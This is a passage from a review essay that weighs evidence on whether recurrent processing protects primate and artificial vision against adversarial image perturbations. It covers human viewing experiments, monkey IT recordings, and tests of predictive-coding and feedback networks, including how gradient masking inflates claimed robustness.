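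Random noise of this size barely affects people. According to the supplementary material, titled *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, they misnamed 13.4% of the noisy pictures and 11.6% of the clean ones. Perturbations built on the ordinary ResNet-50 also had almost no effect. But with perturbations built on the network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

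Gaziv and colleagues could also steer people toward a chosen category. With the same budget, people picked that category 60% of the time, where chance is 11%. For comparison, the researchers blended in a real photograph of the target category within the same budget, which had no effect. The targeted attack also worked on everyday pictures from the internet and social media (55%) and even on pure noise (70%), although the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing.

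People were still somewhat harder to mislead than the networks. Misleading them took perturbations about twice as strong as those needed for a second ResNet-50, which had the same adversarial training but started from different random weights. This comparison may overstate people's robustness, since an attack on one ResNet-50 should transfer more easily to a similar network than to a brain.

The 63-millisecond experiment left open whether recurrence makes unhurried people robust or whether attacks on feedforward networks merely fail to transfer to them. In these results, the attacker misled people without a recurrent model of vision, because a feedforward network with adversarial training was similar enough to human vision. Ordinary attacks therefore fail on people at least partly because they don't transfer, so recurrence can't be the whole explanation.

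Gaziv and colleagues don't claim that people become robust through anything like adversarial training. They regard their figures as lower bounds, because a model closer to human vision should produce stronger perturbations. They used one network design and mainly one way of measuring the perturbation budget, so other designs or measures may give different numbers.

### What longer viewing changes

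A view of 200 milliseconds lasts about as long as a short glance between eye movements, so it hardly counts as time to look. The supplementary material therefore includes a test with viewing times from 17 to 800 milliseconds and a perturbation budget of 20 (about 13 levels per value) instead of 30. The disruption was about as large at 800 milliseconds as at 200, and the same or modestly larger at the shortest times.

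Eight hundred milliseconds is enough for a few glances at different parts of a picture. If later processing could recover the original object, the effect should have shrunk noticeably over that range. The shortest views are less informative because, with no mask after the picture, the brain can keep processing it after it disappears. Even a 17-millisecond view therefore doesn't prevent recurrent processing. The test also doesn't show what people would report after a minute of careful inspection.

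More viewing time does help with other difficult pictures. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) asked people to tell AI-generated pictures from real photographs. With one second to look, people did worse than chance on 43% of the AI-generated pictures. That share fell to 30% with five seconds, 25% with ten and 17% with twenty, and removing the time limit brought no further improvement. These pictures contain errors that a viewer can find by searching, such as objects that couldn't work.

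People also recognise objects in unusual poses better after 150 milliseconds of viewing than after 40. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) lists three possible reasons: the viewer gathers more evidence, recurrent processing has time to finish, or the eyes move to other parts of the object. The experiment can't distinguish between them. All three require the picture to contain evidence for the right answer, and a perturbation made with a robustified network may have removed much of it.

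Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, tested the recurrence explanation from another direction. If people differ from feedforward networks mainly because of later processing, people who get only a glimpse should make mistakes on the same pictures as the networks. The researchers showed people photographs for 8.3 to 267 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and required an answer within 800 milliseconds in the main version. They compared the errors with those of ten networks using

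κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means that both are right about a picture or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a network each get 80% of pictures right. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pictures. A κ of 0.4 would mean they agree on about 81%.

The pictures had added noise or blur because the networks made too few errors on clean ones. Agreement between people and networks rose with viewing time rather than peaking at short exposures. Klein and colleagues conclude that the differences between people and networks arise early in visual processing.

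That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. People are much less accurate after a brief glimpse, and κ tends to be lower when two observers differ in accuracy, which may explain some of the drop in κ. Klein and colleagues also estimate that up to 200 milliseconds remained for recurrent processing before people responded. None of the pictures was adversarial. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that a hurried person sees as a feedforward network does.

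### Has the picture changed its true class?

When 60% of people call an altered photograph of a dog a cat, the attack may have fooled them, or it may have changed the photograph so much that "cat" is now the correct answer. The difference matters for the argument about recurrence because only in the first case did people make a mistake despite having intact feedback and time to answer. In the second, more computation should not change their answer to "dog".

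The small budget seems to favour the first reading, because random noise of the same size leaves the dog perfectly recognisable, as does blending in a faint photograph of a cat. But a skilled artist can turn one animal into another with a few strokes, and an attack on a robustified network seems to make similarly efficient changes. *L-WISE* (2024) instead used perturbations from such networks to strengthen the features of a picture's own category, and people then recognised the picture more easily. This suggests that these perturbations edit the picture's visible content.

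Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that attacks within a standard budget can change what a picture shows. They attacked their best CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify those images. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, or about 280, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and the team judged that the images clearly depicted the wrong class. The other invalid images did not clearly show any class.

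Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of the full attacked set correctly, assuming they got every image right that the network did. Networks trained for robustness may face a similar limit, since the team's extrapolations show their accuracy levelling off near 90% however much computation goes into training. Three raters from one team are too few for a precise estimate. They also saw the clean images after the attacked ones, so familiarity may have widened the gap in accuracy between the two sets. But people do misclassify some attacked images, whatever the exact number. The team adds that people may be unable to work out the original category even with extra time.

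Conversely, a picture can lose its object while the network's answer stays the same. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searched for large changes that leave a network's answer as it was. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network gave every image its original label with near-total confidence, even as the objects dissolved into coloured noise. The largest changes had an ℓ2 norm of about 16, or some 74 levels per value in images this small. A second network, not used in the attack, gave the original label to only 48.5% of the images. The evidence from people points the same way, but it comes from a pilot with five participants. A test that scores answers by the clean image's label would count the first network as perfectly accurate on pictures that no longer show anything recognisable.

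Neither the size of a perturbation nor the label a picture had before the attack can settle what the picture shows. If the standard is instead the judgement of most people who have time to look, the majority can never be wrong. A better test would let people describe the picture in their own words. Gaziv and colleagues offered nine buttons, none of which allowed an answer such as "a dog with cat-like markings". People who gave that answer would have noticed both the object and the attack.

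Until someone runs such a test, the 90% disruption rate is weak evidence that recurrence fails, because many of those pictures may really have changed. The comparison at the same budget gives firmer evidence. Perturbations made with an ordinary network leave the object plainly visible to people but still fool that network. Adversarial training closes much of this gap in a network with no recurrence, though recurrence may still contribute to human robustness.

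## Recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys

Recordings from monkeys provide good evidence that recurrence helps the brain recognise objects in difficult photographs, such as one of a half-hidden dog. It doesn't follow that recurrence protects the brain against an attacker. The difficulty in such photographs is accidental, whereas an attacker picks whichever change does the most damage, including damage it can do to the later, recurrent stages of processing.

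Most of the recordings come from inferior temporal cortex (IT), the area at the top of the pathway for recognising objects.

### Photographs that take the brain longer

*Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019) looked for images that monkeys recognise but AlexNet, a feedforward network, does not, because recognising these might need recurrence. Two monkeys saw 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, for 100 milliseconds each. After each image, the monkey chose between two objects by looking at one of them. AlexNet did the same task.

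The team scored the monkeys and AlexNet with d′, which measures the distance between the evidence for two answers in units of the noise. On 266 "challenge" images, the monkeys beat AlexNet by at least 1.5, roughly the difference between guessing and being right 77% of the time. On 149 control images, their scores were within 0.4 of each other.

The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT. They trained simple classifiers to identify the object from the pattern of firing in each 10-millisecond slice of the response, and noted when the classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys. The median time was 115 milliseconds after the image appeared for control images and 145 for challenge images.

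The neurons began responding to both sets of images at practically the same moment, but from about 135 milliseconds they fired more strongly to the challenge images. Equalising contrast and other simple image properties still left a delay of about 24 milliseconds. The delay was also nearly the same (28 milliseconds) when the monkeys had no task to do while viewing the images, so the extra processing seems to be automatic and not a form of deliberation.

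Thirty milliseconds is enough time for a signal to travel down to the previous area and back, if it needs about 10 milliseconds to pass between neighbouring areas. A masking test fits this account. Masks shown after 34 to 167 milliseconds hurt recognition of the challenge images more than of the other images, and the difference disappeared at 267 milliseconds. As in the human experiments, though, a mask also cuts short the evidence the viewer receives.

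A slow feedforward route into IT could also produce a delay. Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, tested for feedback more directly by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex. Both the monkeys' choices and their IT activity became more like those of feedforward models. If the prefrontal region only received signals from IT, silencing it might have impaired the choices but should not have changed IT activity. This is the best evidence here that IT relies on feedback from other regions.

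In people, brain activity shows a similar delay for partly covered objects. Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, used MEG to record 15 people who saw objects for 34 milliseconds. An object's identity was most readable from the recordings at 139 milliseconds when the object was uncovered and at 199 milliseconds when 60% of it was hidden. A mask made covered objects harder to recognise but had no significant effect on recognition of uncovered ones.

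Covering an object also weakens the signal, which can make it look delayed. The team therefore trained classifiers on uncovered objects and tested them on covered ones, and the reverse. If the signal were only weaker, the transfer should have worked better in one direction than the other. Instead, the times of successful classification shifted later for covered objects, which suggests slower processing.

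Recurrence may also change which features the brain represents. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) finds that in people, recurrence affects early visual cortex first and then a higher object area, where it shifts the representation from features of intermediate complexity to more complex ones.

### More layers in place of loops

These findings don't show that a machine needs recurrence to recognise the same pictures. AlexNet's activity explained about 44% of the explainable variation in IT responses between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% later on. Kar and colleagues found that feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better, by about 6 percentage points. CORnet, a shallow network with recurrent connections, also predicted them better. This would be expected if extra layers perform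 some of the computation that a recurrent network does by reusing its layers. The deeper networks also failed on fewer images, and the monkeys' IT took even longer on the images these networks still got wrong.

In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) showed 218 people objects from eight categories for 50 milliseconds, having excluded 13 others for low accuracy. The objects appeared either plain or in one of 16 altered forms, with parts hidden or deleted, clutter behind them, or some of their spatial structure scrambled. Masks lowered people's accuracy on the harder alterations but had no significant effect on the easier ones, so recognizing the harder images probably relied on recurrence.

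The researchers then gave the same test to fifteen networks. Some were feedforward, and others had lateral connections, top-down connections or both. Accuracy rose with the number of parameters (r = 0.69). Once they controlled for size, recurrent connections made a difference of about 1.3 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The kind of recurrence also made little difference. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones made mistakes that were less like those of humans.

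Fifteen networks are too few to rule out a modest benefit from recurrence. The largest, VGG16, is feedforward and scored about 10% above the others, so it has a lot of influence on the result. The recurrent networks all ran for five steps, and none was trained on pictures chosen to require recurrence. Maniquet and colleagues point out that counting units instead of parameters would favour recurrence, since a loop adds computation without adding units.

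The two studies are compatible. Primates seem to use recurrence for difficult images, while an artificial network can get much of the same benefit from being bigger. But neither study used adversarial images.

### Perturbations aimed at single neurons

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked the neurons themselves. Nobody can compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so they built a stand-in for it and improved the stand-in each day:

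1. They took a ResNet-50 with adversarial training and added a layer to predict the firing of 21 sites in one monkey's IT.
2. For each site, they calculated the perturbations that the model predicted would raise or lower its firing the most.
3. They showed the monkey the clean and altered images in shuffled order and counted the spikes.
4. They retrained the whole model on those counts, took new photographs and began again.

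The experiment ran for six days. With the smallest budget, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. None of the earlier experiments on people used the subjects' responses to improve the attacks in this way.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) found that different networks can predict brain responses about equally well, but that tiny perturbations change the predictions of standard networks more than those of robustified ones. An attack built on a standard model may exploit a weakness of the model that the neuron doesn't share, which was a reason to start from a robustified network.

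Guo and colleagues defined a site's sensitivity at budget ε as

s(ε) = average over images x of [ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

r(x) is the site's response to image x, and σ is the standard deviation of its responses across many clean images. A sensitivity of 1 means the perturbation changes the response by as much as it typically varies between clean images. Dividing by σ puts spikes per second and the arbitrary units of an artificial network on the same scale.

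Neurons are noisy, so two showings of the same picture rarely produce the same count, and the absolute value in the formula would make that noise look like sensitivity. The team therefore treated a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model predicted, and as negative otherwise. Noise then cancels out on average, but any wrong prediction makes the neuron look more robust than it is.

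The ℓ2 budgets ranged from 1 to 10. A budget of 1 is too small to turn one pixel from black to white, which takes √3 ≈ 1.73. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 1 changes each color value by about 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a budget of 10 changes it by about 6.6. In a separate test, people who compared clean and altered images at a budget of 1 were right 51% of the time, where chance is 50%.

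Adversarial perturbations changed the activity of units in an ordinary ResNet-50 by more than ten times its normal variation. The IT sites were roughly ten times less sensitive, as one would expect if primate vision is robust. But units in two robustified networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The sensitivity measured at the IT sites is a lower bound, because the attacks on them relied on an imperfect model, whereas the networks faced white-box attacks from 100 random starting points.

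If a site normally fires least for dogs, for example, the perturbations could also make it fire as strongly for an altered dog image as for its preferred category. This took an average budget of about 4. At a budget of 10, the altered images drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories, even though the images usually looked nothing like those categories.

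The recordings come from a small sample of sites in a single animal, and the match between sites and units is rough because an electrode site picks up several neurons, while the units Guo and colleagues chose average their activity over the whole picture. It is therefore safer to conclude that the sites and units are about equally sensitive than to rank them. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that recurrence makes IT neurons far more robust than anything in a feedforward network. These neurons are in a brain with extensive feedback, yet adversarial training gave units in a feedforward network about the same stability.

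### From one neuron to the animal's choice

Guo and colleagues were puzzled that perception seems robust when the neurons behind it are not. They suggested that primate vision may not be robust after all, or that the brain corrects the neurons' errors, either across the population of IT neurons or in a later area.

In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) deny that there is a puzzle. They argue that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system, because robustness depends on how the system combines its neurons. If the perturbations did not fool the monkey, they reason, IT must spread information about an object's category over many neurons, and disrupting one of them shows little about perception.

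A simple case shows that the logic is sound. Suppose a later area adds up the responses of 100 sites, and each site's average response differs by one standard deviation between cats and dogs. The two totals then differ by 100 single-site standard deviations. An attacker who shifts one site by three standard deviations moves the total 3% of the way from dog to cat, so the animal still sees a dog.

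But a perturbation that pushed every site by only half a standard deviation would move the same sum by 50, to the boundary between the two animals. Spreading information over many neurons therefore protects against an attack on one of them but does not protect against an attack on the sum. The commenters also assume that the monkey was not fooled, which nobody had tested, since the monkey only had to keep its eyes still.

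Attackers can push several sites at once. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) typically recorded from ten IT sites at a time in three monkeys, designed perturbations overnight and tested them the next day. They chose a pattern of increases across the sites and tried to produce it without changing anything else. On average, the population moved 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction, about two and a half times as far as it moved in unwanted ones. The model had predicted even larger and more selective effects. Ten sites are a tiny part of IT, so this doesn't show that the animal would misname anything, but it removes one reason to think a population code is safe.

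### Human faces that pass for monkeys

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, had already attacked a population of neurons and then checked what the animals reported. They fitted a model based on ResNet-101 to the responses of 22 neurons in one monkey, in a part of IT that responds mainly to faces. Without using category labels, they altered 40 photographs of human faces until the model's predicted response pattern across all 22 neurons came close to the average pattern for monkey faces.

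The largest perturbation had a mean squared error of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, or a root-mean-square change of 10 levels per value, compared with about 84 typically between two unaltered faces. Changes of this size are plainly visible, as Guo and colleagues object, but control perturbations of the same size had much less effect.

| Who or what judged the altered human faces | Share taken for monkey faces |
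|---|---|
| Classifiers reading neurons in three monkeys | 32%, 35% and 38% |
| Two other monkeys choosing by touch | 56% and 46% |
| Four people online | 24% |

In the monkey whose neurons the team had modelled, the classifiers labelled only 2.6% of clean human faces as monkeys, attacks built on the ResNet alone never succeeded, and blending in a real monkey face worked 7% of the time. People labelled about 3% of clean human faces as monkeys. The neurons still represented 98% of the altered pictures as faces of some kind, so the perturbation hadn't simply ruined the pictures.

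The touchscreen results are better evidence about recurrence than the recordings are. Monkeys and people saw each picture for a full second before answering, long enough for feedback and several eye movements. The attack still worked on the monkeys for about half the pictures. It worked less well on people, but only four people saw the largest perturbation, and Yuan and colleagues had built it from a monkey's neurons. They had also excluded 33 of their 73 participants for scoring 95% or less on clean faces. Because there were only two possible answers, some of the mistakes may also have been uncertain guesses, as in the human experiments with cats and dogs.

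One of the monkeys then underwent a month of adversarial training, in which it was rewarded for classifying altered faces by their original category. Its error rate on new altered human faces fell from 48% to 27% after a week and to 10% by the end of the month, close to its 5% on unaltered ones. The viewing time allowed stayed the same, so the improvement came from learning.

This also suggests that the altered pictures still contained information about the originals. But the monkey may have learned to recognise the perturbation itself, and to answer "human" whenever it saw a human face with that distortion. The new test images came from the same model as the training images, whereas an adaptive attacker would have refitted the model to the trained monkey and attacked again.

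### When the spikes were counted

Whether the recordings are evidence against recurrence conferring robustness depends on when the neurons responded incorrectly. Recurrence could have corrected an early error a few dozen milliseconds later, and averaging over the whole response would hide the correction.

| Recording | Period over which the team measured firing, after the image appeared |
|---|---|
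| Guo and colleagues | 70 to 170 ms |
| Yuan and colleagues, two monkeys | 100 to 200 ms |
| Yuan and colleagues, third monkey | 120 to 290 ms |
| Kar and colleagues | successive slices of 10 ms |

The first three periods all include 145 milliseconds, the median time at which IT solved the challenge images, so they capture some recurrent activity along with the first response. But averaging over a period can hide whether feedback corrected the effect of a perturbation. If a perturbation raises a neuron's firing by 100 spikes per second for the first 50 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond period, and feedback then cancels the rise completely, the average rise is 50 spikes per second. The average is the same if the perturbation raises firing by 50 spikes per second throughout and feedback does nothing to reduce it.

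The neural code also changes within these periods, so an average over 100 milliseconds mixes different stages of the response. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream are consistent with hierarchical error signals* (2018) reports that neurons in areas below the top of the pathway changed their preferences among arrangements of face parts about 30 milliseconds after their first response. According to The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), cells in the face-selective areas respond to any object at first and then become selective for faces. Kar and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on IT activity at 100 to 130 milliseconds did not work on later activity.

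An earlier cut-off would not isolate a feedforward response either. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (2014) cites evidence that feedback can affect the area immediately below within 10 milliseconds.

The attack succeeded about as often on Yuan's third monkey (35%) as on the other two (32% and 38%), although the third monkey's neurons were measured later and for longer. We would expect a lower rate if later processing generally repaired the damage, but the comparison is weak because the monkeys also differed in how selective their neurons were for faces.

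Analysing neural responses to adversarial images in 10-millisecond slices would be more informative. *The Influence of Expectations on Recurrent Processing During Challenging Image Recognition* (Ortiz, Schmitt and de Lange, 2025) describes a plan for a similar study in people, using MEG and perturbations from a robustified ResNet-50 with ℓ2 budgets of 7.5 and 10. It reports only behavioural data from seven people, without statistical tests, and the MEG recordings had not yet been made. Participants seemed slower and less accurate on the altered images of animals, even though each image was shown for half a second.

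A MEG signal that first matched the attacker's category and then switched to the true one would be better evidence that recurrence defends against attack than a later peak in the signal. A later peak would not be enough, because covered objects and other hard pictures also produce one. If the signal stayed on the attacker's category, the extra processing would have led to the wrong answer.

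## Image networks with recurrent and feedback connections

The most direct way to test whether recurrence protects a network is to build a recurrent network and attack it. Attackers can compute an artificial network's gradients through every recurrent loop, which they can't do in experiments on people and monkeys. These tests often find that recurrence makes a network somewhat harder to fool, but most of the gains are small, and some shrink or disappear when the attack properly accounts for the recurrence.

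### Predictive coding

Many of these networks borrow from predictive coding, a theory that each stage of processing in the brain predicts the activity of the stage below, and that the brain adjusts both stages to reduce the prediction error. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) presented software that adds this process to an existing image network. They tried it on VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two feedforward networks already trained on ImageNet. They kept the original weights fixed and added feedback connections, which they trained on clean images, without labels, to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above.

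The resulting network processes an image as follows:

1. An ordinary feedforward pass sets the activity of every layer.
2. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the network measures the error.
3. Starting from the bottom, each layer updates its activity.
4. The network repeats the second and third steps for a fixed number of timesteps.

The update rule for layer n is

eₙ(t+1) = β · F(eₙ₋₁(t+1)) + λ · dₙ(t) + (1 − β − λ) · eₙ(t) − α · ∇εₙ₋₁(t)

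Here eₙ is the layer's activity, and F is the original feedforward operation, so the β term brings in the latest activity from the layer below. dₙ is the prediction from layer n+1, and the λ term moves eₙ towards it. The third term keeps some of the layer's previous activity. εₙ₋₁ is the mean squared error in layer n's own prediction of the layer below, and the last term changes eₙ in the direction that reduces this error, while the image stays fixed throughout.

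The default settings were β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, which give feedback fairly little influence. Suppose an attack changes a layer's feedforward input from c, its value for the clean image, to a, and the layer above still predicts c perfectly. If we ignore the small error-correction term, the layer's activity e settles where e = 0.8a + 0.1c + 0.1e, or about 0.89a + 0.11c, so feedback removes about a ninth of the distortion in that layer. Corrections can add up over several layers, but a perfect prediction is unrealistic because the attack distorts the upper layers too. If the upper layers already represent the wrong class, such as a cat, their feedback may pull the lower layers towards that class.

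With feedback, both networks became more accurate over successive timesteps on images with random noise, and their reconstructions moved closer to the clean originals. But their average score across 19 kinds of image corruption did not improve with the default settings. It improved only after Choksi and colleagues tuned them.

For the adversarial tests, the team picked 1,000 images that each network classified correctly at every timestep, and tried to push each image towards a chosen wrong class. Two of the attacks used gradients. A third, HopSkipJump, needs only the network's final answers, and the team ran it on EfficientNetB0 with 100 images. On average, attack success fell with more timesteps for both networks and all the attacks, although the trend reversed at a few perturbation sizes. The graphs show only the change from the first pass, not how many attacks still succeeded. Choksi and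 colleagues say that their networks remain far from the best defences.

At timestep 0 the network is identical to the original feedforward one, so the improvement must come from the later timesteps and not from differently trained feedforward weights. The team did not compare the recurrent network with a feedforward network of equal depth or compute. They also did not specify whether the attack gradients passed through every timestep.

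An appendix to the same paper shows how a poorly tuned feedforward baseline can exaggerate the advantage of a recurrent network. An earlier predictive coding network had reached a little over 70% accuracy on clean images from CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, while its feedforward counterpart reached about 60%. Choksi and colleagues adjusted the feedforward network's learning rate and got 70%. With extra normalisation layers, it averaged 72%, level with the recurrent network. Poor tuning could exaggerate a gain in robustness in the same way.

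In *Predictive Coding inspired convolutional networks can capture the neural dynamics*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues found that Predify's recurrence made VGG16 match human brain-wave recordings better, especially for hard images. They did not test the network against adversarial attacks, so the closer match to the brain is not evidence of robustness.

### Generating features from a guess

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, had already tried a related design. They cited the 63-millisecond experiment as a sign that people are easier to fool without recurrent feedback, which is more than that experiment could establish. In their network, the class scores, the image features and a record of which units were active all have to agree with one another. It works towards agreement like this:

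1. The early layers turn the image into a set of features, and the rest of the network produces class scores.
2. A feedback pathway runs from the class scores back down through the recorded units and generates the features that such an object ought to have.
3. The network moves its current features part of the way towards the generated ones.
4. The later layers process the blended features and produce new class scores, and the cycle starts again.

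The third step follows the rule

h(t+1) = h(t) + η · (g(t+1) − h(t))

where h stands for the current features, g for the generated ones and η for the step size. For CIFAR-10 the team used a step size of 0.1 and two iterations, so 0.9² = 81% of the original features remained in the mix at the end. The feedback pathway starts from the full set of class scores, not just the winning class, so a wrong first guess doesn't entirely determine what it generates.

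The team first trained a small version on clean images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothes. This version resisted attacks better than the same network without feedback. Training with more iterations increased the benefit, and a network trained with five iterations corrected more of its mistakes the longer it ran. The improvement also grew with the perturbation budget.

They then combined feedback with adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, one iteration of feedback raised accuracy under the most damaging attack from 77.09% to 79.55%. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The feedback network's prediction can come from its last iteration or from the average of all its iterations.

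| Attack | Accuracy without feedback | With feedback, last iteration | With feedback, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| Gradient attack on the first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| Gradient attack through every iteration | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| Gradient-free attack on the first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| Gradient-free attack through every iteration | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |
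| Transfer from the network without feedback | – | 66.19% | 67.09% |

Huang and colleagues rightly judged each network by its lowest score. By that measure, feedback added 6.6 percentage points. But the feedback network ran its later layers three times instead of once, and the team did not test a feedforward network with equivalent depth or compute. Its training objective also had extra terms, including one that rewarded it for reconstructing the clean image's features from the attacked image. Some of the 6.6 points may come from that objective rather than from feedback.

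### How a loop can hide a weakness

A one-number network shows how recurrence can defeat a gradient attack without making anything more robust. Let the network start from an input x and repeat the rule

h(t+1) = tanh(2 · h(t)), with h(0) = x

and let it answer "dog" if h ends up positive and "cat" if it ends up negative. With x = 0.1, the activity rises to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and soon settles near 0.96. The first step multiplies a small change in x by about 1.9, but each step near the settled value multiplies it by about 0.17. After 20 steps the derivative of the output with respect to x is about 10⁻¹². A gradient attack on the final output finds almost no slope to follow, and the network looks very stable.

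Yet any x below zero still produces "cat", just as it would if the network classified x by its sign, without a loop. An attacker only has to lower x by slightly more than 0.1, and can find this change by attacking the first step, where the gradient is still usable. Recurrence would make this network more robust only if it changed which inputs produce which answer.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists two ways a defence can spoil gradients besides making them vanish or explode. It can include a step whose derivative is missing, unstable or wrong, or it can make random choices, which change the gradient from run to run. Athalye and colleagues developed attacks to get round all three problems. If a step has no derivative, for example, an attacker can run it normally and substitute a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the defence makes random choices,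 the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

The CIFAR-10 results for the generative feedback network show the same problem. An attack that uses the whole computation should do at least as much damage as one that uses only the first pass, but it did less. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's switching units, which have no proper derivative, so the attack had to approximate one. The other reason they give is that unrolling the loop makes the network several times deeper.

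In one variant, trained with more weight on clean images, the averaged answers were 68.76% accurate under the gradient attack through every iteration but 44.60% accurate under the attack on the first pass. Going by the first result alone, feedback would appear to add 26 points to the 42.31% accuracy of the network without it, but the true gain was at most 2.3 points.

The gradient-free attack, which estimates a useful direction from the network's outputs at random nearby points, gives further reason for doubt. When it followed every iteration, the feedback network was less accurate than the feedforward one, by 15 points with the last iteration and 8 with the average. Using real gradients instead of the estimate lowered the feedforward network's accuracy by a further 24 points. Using the real gradient through every iteration lowered the feedback network's accuracy (last iteration) by only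 2 points more than the estimate did.

If good gradients helped an attacker equally against both networks, accuracy with feedback would fall to about 27%, below the 42% without it. This extrapolation is crude, and a better attack might find a smaller drop. But it means the 6.6-point gain is an upper bound for that comparison, and feedback may have given no real benefit.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside a network. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, they argue that the five warning signs of hidden gradients that researchers often look for do not cover every case, so the absence of all five is not conclusive evidence that a defence is sound, though researchers often treat it as proof.

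*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined a wider family of defences that optimise something for each input. "Adaptive" in the title describes the defence, not the attacker. Predictive coding loosely belongs to this family, since it adjusts a network's activity to reduce an error on each image. Under careful attack, none of the defences tested significantly improved on a static one, and some weakened the underlying network while using more computation. A gain measured with an ordinary attack therefore deserves little trust. The results give no reason to think that the approach can't work, and Croce and colleagues still consider it promising.

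### A filter modelled on the retina

In a more recent case, the benefit disappeared entirely when the attack went through the recurrent loop. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, modelled the electrical connections between neighbouring light-sensitive cells in the eye. Each pixel drives one cell, and current flows between neighbours in proportion to the difference in their voltages, which smooths the picture. The model runs for a simulated 300 milliseconds, then passes the cells' peak voltages to an ordinary image network as a new picture. The filter has fixed settings and is not trained.

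On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, three networks with this filter were 47.52%, 68.41% and 43.61% accurate under a 30-step gradient attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 (slightly under 8/255). With other ways of cleaning up the image, such as JPEG compression, accuracy was about 10%. Also training the networks on images with random black and white dots raised the three accuracies to 83.09%, 69.13% and 84.98%, compared with about 89% for an ordinary network with no attack.

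But Yue and colleagues had built the attacked images without the filter and applied it to them afterwards, so the attacker knew nothing about it. They then rewrote the filter as a recurrent network of 600 steps and let the attack's gradient pass through all of them. The attack now succeeded, producing perturbations much like those that fool an unprotected network, and the filter's advantage was gone. The team concludes that the filter probably masks the true gradient. (Their introduction describes this as a gradient used in training, but the experiment fed it to the attacks.)

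They suggest that the real visual system may benefit from the same effect, because the cortex sends no signals back to the retina. This argument confuses feedback within the brain with the information an attacker needs. The missing connection might prevent the brain from adjusting its retina, but an attacker who has a good model of the retina can still calculate how a change in the picture would affect later stages.

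The team did not compare the filter with a feedforward network of equal depth. That comparison would add little, given what happened when the gradient passed through the filter.

### Feedback tested only on noise

People often cite robustness to noise as a reason to expect robustness to attacks. *Deep Feedback Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025) describes a network that feeds its high-level output back into its input, alongside the image, for five rounds. A decay factor shrinks each successive update so that the activity settles. When Calhas and Oliveira added random noise to small ImageNet pictures, the feedback model was more accurate than a feedforward one at every noise level.

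Without noise, the feedback model scored 41.83% and the feedforward model 36.31%. At the highest noise level, they scored 27.80% and 26.04%, drops of 14.0 and 10.3 points. Feedback made the network more accurate, but this experiment gives no evidence that it made the network less sensitive to noise. The paper includes no adversarial attack.

Calhas and Oliveira used a better control than most work on the subject. For tests on medical images, they also trained a version of their model with the same number of rounds, parameters and operations, but with the feedback signal set to zero after the first round. On breast scans, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.771 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The version without feedback scored 0.862 and the full model 0.881, so most of the gain did not depend on feedback. Across their datasets, the full model did better on balance (p = 0.015),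 though not on every one.

Even this control is incomplete, because with the feedback set to zero, the later rounds all receive the same input, so they repeat the same computation and add no useful depth. A feedforward network with five times as many layers would have been a stronger control.

### More refinement steps in a motion network

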